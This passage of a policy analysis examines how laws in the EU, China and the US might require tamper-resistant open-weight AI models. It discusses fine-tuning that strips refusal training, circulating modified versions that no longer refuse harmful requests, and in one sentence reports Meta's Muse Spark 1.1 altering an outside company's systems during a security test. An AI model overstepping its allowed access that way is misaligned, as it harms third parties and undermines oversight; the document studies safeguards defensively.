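| Strong filter | 50 | 62 | Pass | Pass |

Developers could comply with refusal training alone if the regulator tests models as released, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. If the regulator retrains each model before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, only a model with the strong filter passes. The law would then require tamper resistance from the most dangerous models without using the term, and developers could choose how to achieve it.

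### What current laws and proposals demand

The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on some open-weight models. It excuses free and open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

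The Act does not specify how a developer should mitigate a risk. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they release the model. The code also suggests filtering training data. A signatory that publishes a dangerous model's weights would struggle to defend relying on refusal training alone. But the code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust", and companies can refuse to sign. OpenAI and Mistral signed in 2025, Meta declined, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

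China's draft export controls could cover weights too. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that the draft would require a license to export any large model that took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need a license because of its size alone.

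The model controls do not cover access through a website, an app or a programming interface, or technology that is already public. New open-weight releases are not exempt, but Token Runner found that they are among the cases that would be licensed automatically. Each leading open-weight model would therefore still need a license from Beijing, which could presumably make a filter a condition of the license later.

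AsiaOne reports that the draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If officials applied this to general-purpose models that write malware well, it would in effect cap hacking ability. They could just as easily apply it only to specialized tools.

Public comments on the draft closed on November 15. Companies have had to register exports of listed technology since the day the draft appeared. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing. Registration is not a license, so this doesn't show how Beijing would treat a model it considered dangerous.

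*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for advanced AI that were before the US Congress in early December. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards.

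The original FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July version would require large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The framework would cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, deployment decisions, and "model-weight cybersecurity". This cybersecurity means protecting the weights from theft, which is different from tamper resistance and irrelevant once the developer releases the weights.

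The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could give a developer a reason to filter hacking data out of the training data for a model that businesses use as an agent. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because the liability covers unintended actions and an attacker intends what the model does.

In July 2026, American officials considered measures with a different purpose. They accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. The Entity List restricts what companies may sell to a listed firm, so a designation could cut off Moonshot's chip supply without stopping anyone from downloading Kimi.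 Officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and Lawfare mentions talk of making companies liable for hosting them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Testing and mitigation for models with systemic risk | Not by name; the voluntary code mentions fine-tuning attacks |
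| China's draft export list | Draft; registration already required | License to export leading models, automatic for open releases | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Published frameworks and outside evaluation | Not in the sponsors' or press summaries |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Not in press summaries |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing and safety standards | Not in press summaries |
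| US restrictions on Chinese models | Considered in July | Sanctions, or a ban on business use | No |

None of these measures, as described so far, requires tamper resistance as such, though the European code comes closest. The MONITOR and SAFE proposals could come to require it without new legislation if the regulator retrained open-weight models before deciding whether to approve them.

### The dispute of July 2026

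Technology companies answered the American threats with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. Its first 25 signers included Microsoft, Hugging Face and open-model developers such as Meta, Mistral and Reflection. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI also abstained at first but signed over the weekend.

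The signers concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also consider it dangerous to depend on a few closed models, which can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, whereas more people can find and fix flaws in an open model.

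Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 after its break-in supports the letter's argument about defenders. The letter's request to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" is weaker, because nobody can recall released weights after a harm has been demonstrated. Many signers, including Nvidia and Meta, also profit from open models.

Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agrees with the signers that open weights increase competition and give customers control. He also thinks a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses," and would mostly shield American AI companies from competition.

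Amodei disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and biology is his main example. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even if everything went well. He wants mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from startups and universities. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because preventing biological weapons is in China's interest too.

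One side seems to be right about hacking and the other about biology. A defender with a good hacking model can find and fix a flaw, perhaps within days, but a hospital with a good biology model cannot vaccinate a city. Both sides agree about the ban, and their reasoning holds for deliberate attackers. A ban might prevent some accidents with agents that businesses run, but nationality is a poor guide to which agents are dangerous.

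Amodei's proposal would do little for a protected release by itself. His statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that does badly in testing, and without a consequence the developer could publish it anyway. Anthropic would also benefit from anything that slows open models. Its later lobbying was milder than the statement suggests. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes a leaked draft bill that the company was circulating in October for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

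The industry campaign may have achieved more than its letter asked for, since the Trump administration's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open weights, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently have exempted that version from review. MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models as a category, but he does not think a separate business decision to publish the weights should excuse a developer from reducing risks.

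### Old weights and foreign weights

No law can recall weights that people have already downloaded, even if the European Commission orders a developer to withdraw the model from the market. A law therefore matters only for models that surpass the unprotected ones released before it took effect.

Delay makes this worse. Although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be June 2028 if Congress passed it today. If open models stay half a year behind closed ones and nobody protects them before then, attackers could keep an open model as capable as the best closed models of December 2027.

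A law in one country can also create the penalty it is meant to remove. Suppose an American developer has 100 customers, 40 of them in the United States, and a Chinese rival offers an equally good, unprotected model. As before, knowledge removal seriously hurts five customers in every hundred, fine-tuning resistance slightly hurts all of them, and switching is free.

| Who must protect their models | Customers lost after knowledge removal | Customers lost after fine-tuning resistance | Can attackers get an equally good unprotected model? |
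|---|---|---|---|
| American developers only | 5 | 100 | Yes |
| Developers of any model that American businesses use | 3 | 60 | Yes |
| All developers in both countries | 0 | 0 | Only one from before the law |

If a law applies only to American developers, this company loses as many customers as it would by protecting its model voluntarily, and it can no longer choose to leave the model unprotected. If the law also covers foreign models that American businesses use, the company keeps its home market. That extension doesn't affect attackers, who are worse off only if the Chinese developer also has to protect its model.

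An analysis in Just Security makes a similar point about shutting down American open-weight development altogether. Most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to build frontier models and will build on open ones, so a shutdown would probably push them toward Chinese models without slowing China down. The objection is much weaker against a biology filter, because a university that loses almost nothing by using a filtered American model has little reason to switch to a Chinese one.

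### Where a government could enforce a rule

MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous open models could be enforced. Someone who wants such a model has to download it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of them are subject to American law. He compares the ban to gun laws, which improve public safety even though criminals break them. A dangerous model would survive on the dark web, but ordinary companies wouldn't look for it there.

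His argument is strongest for very large models. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs so much hardware that most attackers would have to rent it. But to block the model, a cloud company would need to recognize it on a customer's rented machines. Comparing files with a list of banned ones would fail after any retraining, because retraining changes the model's weights. Inspecting what customers run would work better, but it would remove the privacy that draws many of them to open models. This kind of control would have almost no effect on small models, since they run on a home computer.

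Hosting sites are easier to regulate than cloud providers. They could refuse a new model until its developer supplies test results, and remove the thousands of modified versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. Determined attackers would find copies elsewhere. A rule requiring this would probably affect what businesses download more than what attackers can get, and would protect a careful developer's home market.

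Export controls have worked very differently on closed models than on open-weight ones. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No order could have switched off the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worldwide. Khawam argues that controls can still work for open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

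Controlling downloads is a poor option. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wants the weights, which would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse, according to another analysis in Just Security. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that in January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of certain closed weights but exempted published ones. The exemption avoided the need to control downloads, but a company could have escaped the rule by publishing its weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

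Keeping powerful chips from China is a more indirect route. Amodei supports it mainly for military reasons, but he notes that it would also hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law. If Chinese models fell further behind as a result, attackers would have less capable models to download. The restriction would not favor protected models, because Moonshot needs chips as much as Z.ai does.

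A government could also encourage protection through its own spending, by having ministries, public hospitals and state universities buy only services that run on protected models. Foreign and domestic developers could both qualify, so they would earn something by protecting their models, and no regulator would have to pursue foreign companies. Procurement would not directly affect attackers, who don't sell to public buyers, but it could pay for research that makes protection cheaper. Its effect would depend on public buyers' share of the open-weight market, which none of the usage surveys measures.

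Few governments would need to agree on a requirement, which is perhaps the best answer to the problem of borders. The companies behind the leading open models of 2026 are in China, the United States and France. China matters most, and Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He also describes less drastic options, such as keeping key information out of the training data. He notes that China's rules for generative AI already cover every stage of development from the data onward, so a Chinese requirement to filter training data would fit existing practice fairly well.

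Beijing may not be in a hurry, because officials may expect to have time to react. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, which are about half a year ahead, will probably meet any extraordinary danger first. However, in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible where the common interest is clear, narrow and technical. He adds that the United States would have more leverage if every model, foreign or domestic, had to meet American safety rules to enter the American market.

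The number of developers will not stay small, because the cost of training a given level of ability keeps falling. Thresholds based on computing can also miss capable models. Using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time, as Reflection's Beam does, reaches the European threshold only after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6\times 23.4\times 10^{9}}\approx 7.1\times10^{13}$$

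tokens, or about 71 trillion. It would need ten times as many to reach China's. European regulators can designate a model on other grounds, and the Chinese draft has its top-ten rule. But a top-ten rule depends on what rivals release, as DeepSeek's own tiers do. A model of modest size could escape it by waiting until enough others have overtaken it.

### A standard that developers could meet

A legal duty to protect models also needs a test that separates good protection from bad. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that there is no shared standard for deciding whether to publish weights, and suggest that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users. They think it is far too early to give up on current safeguards, even though those safeguards have weaknesses.

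The law could prescribe a method, such as filtering certain subjects out of the training data. Compliance would be easy to describe but hard to verify without access to the data. Developers could also comply with a bad filter, and even Moonshot's mild filter would have been enough.

The law would do better to prescribe a result than a method. It could require a model to stay below a set score on a dangerous-capability test after the regulator has retrained it with a given amount of computing and data. The effect would depend on those amounts. If the regulator could retrain for only a few hundred steps, some existing protections against fine-tuning might pass, but an attacker could train for longer. If the regulator could use a budget that a serious criminal group could afford, there may be no current method that would pass the test for hacking, and the requirement would become a ban on publishing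 capable models. A ban might be the right policy for some dangers, but legislators should choose it openly.

The test must also be large enough to give a reliable result. The 9.5-point gap between Moonshot's filtered and unfiltered models may reflect a difference of two tasks. A regulator would need roughly 200 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, or developers would train their models on them.

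In the United States, a rule that requires permission before publishing weights could violate the First Amendment if weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building the protections for speech into any licensing system anyway. The constitutional risk affects approval schemes like the MONITOR Act's more than rules about what the government buys.

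A legislator could most plausibly start with biology, because the filter costs little and O'Brien and colleagues have already shown how to test it with a fixed amount of retraining. But before a government makes such a filter compulsory, someone would have to show that it works on a model hundreds of times larger than theirs.
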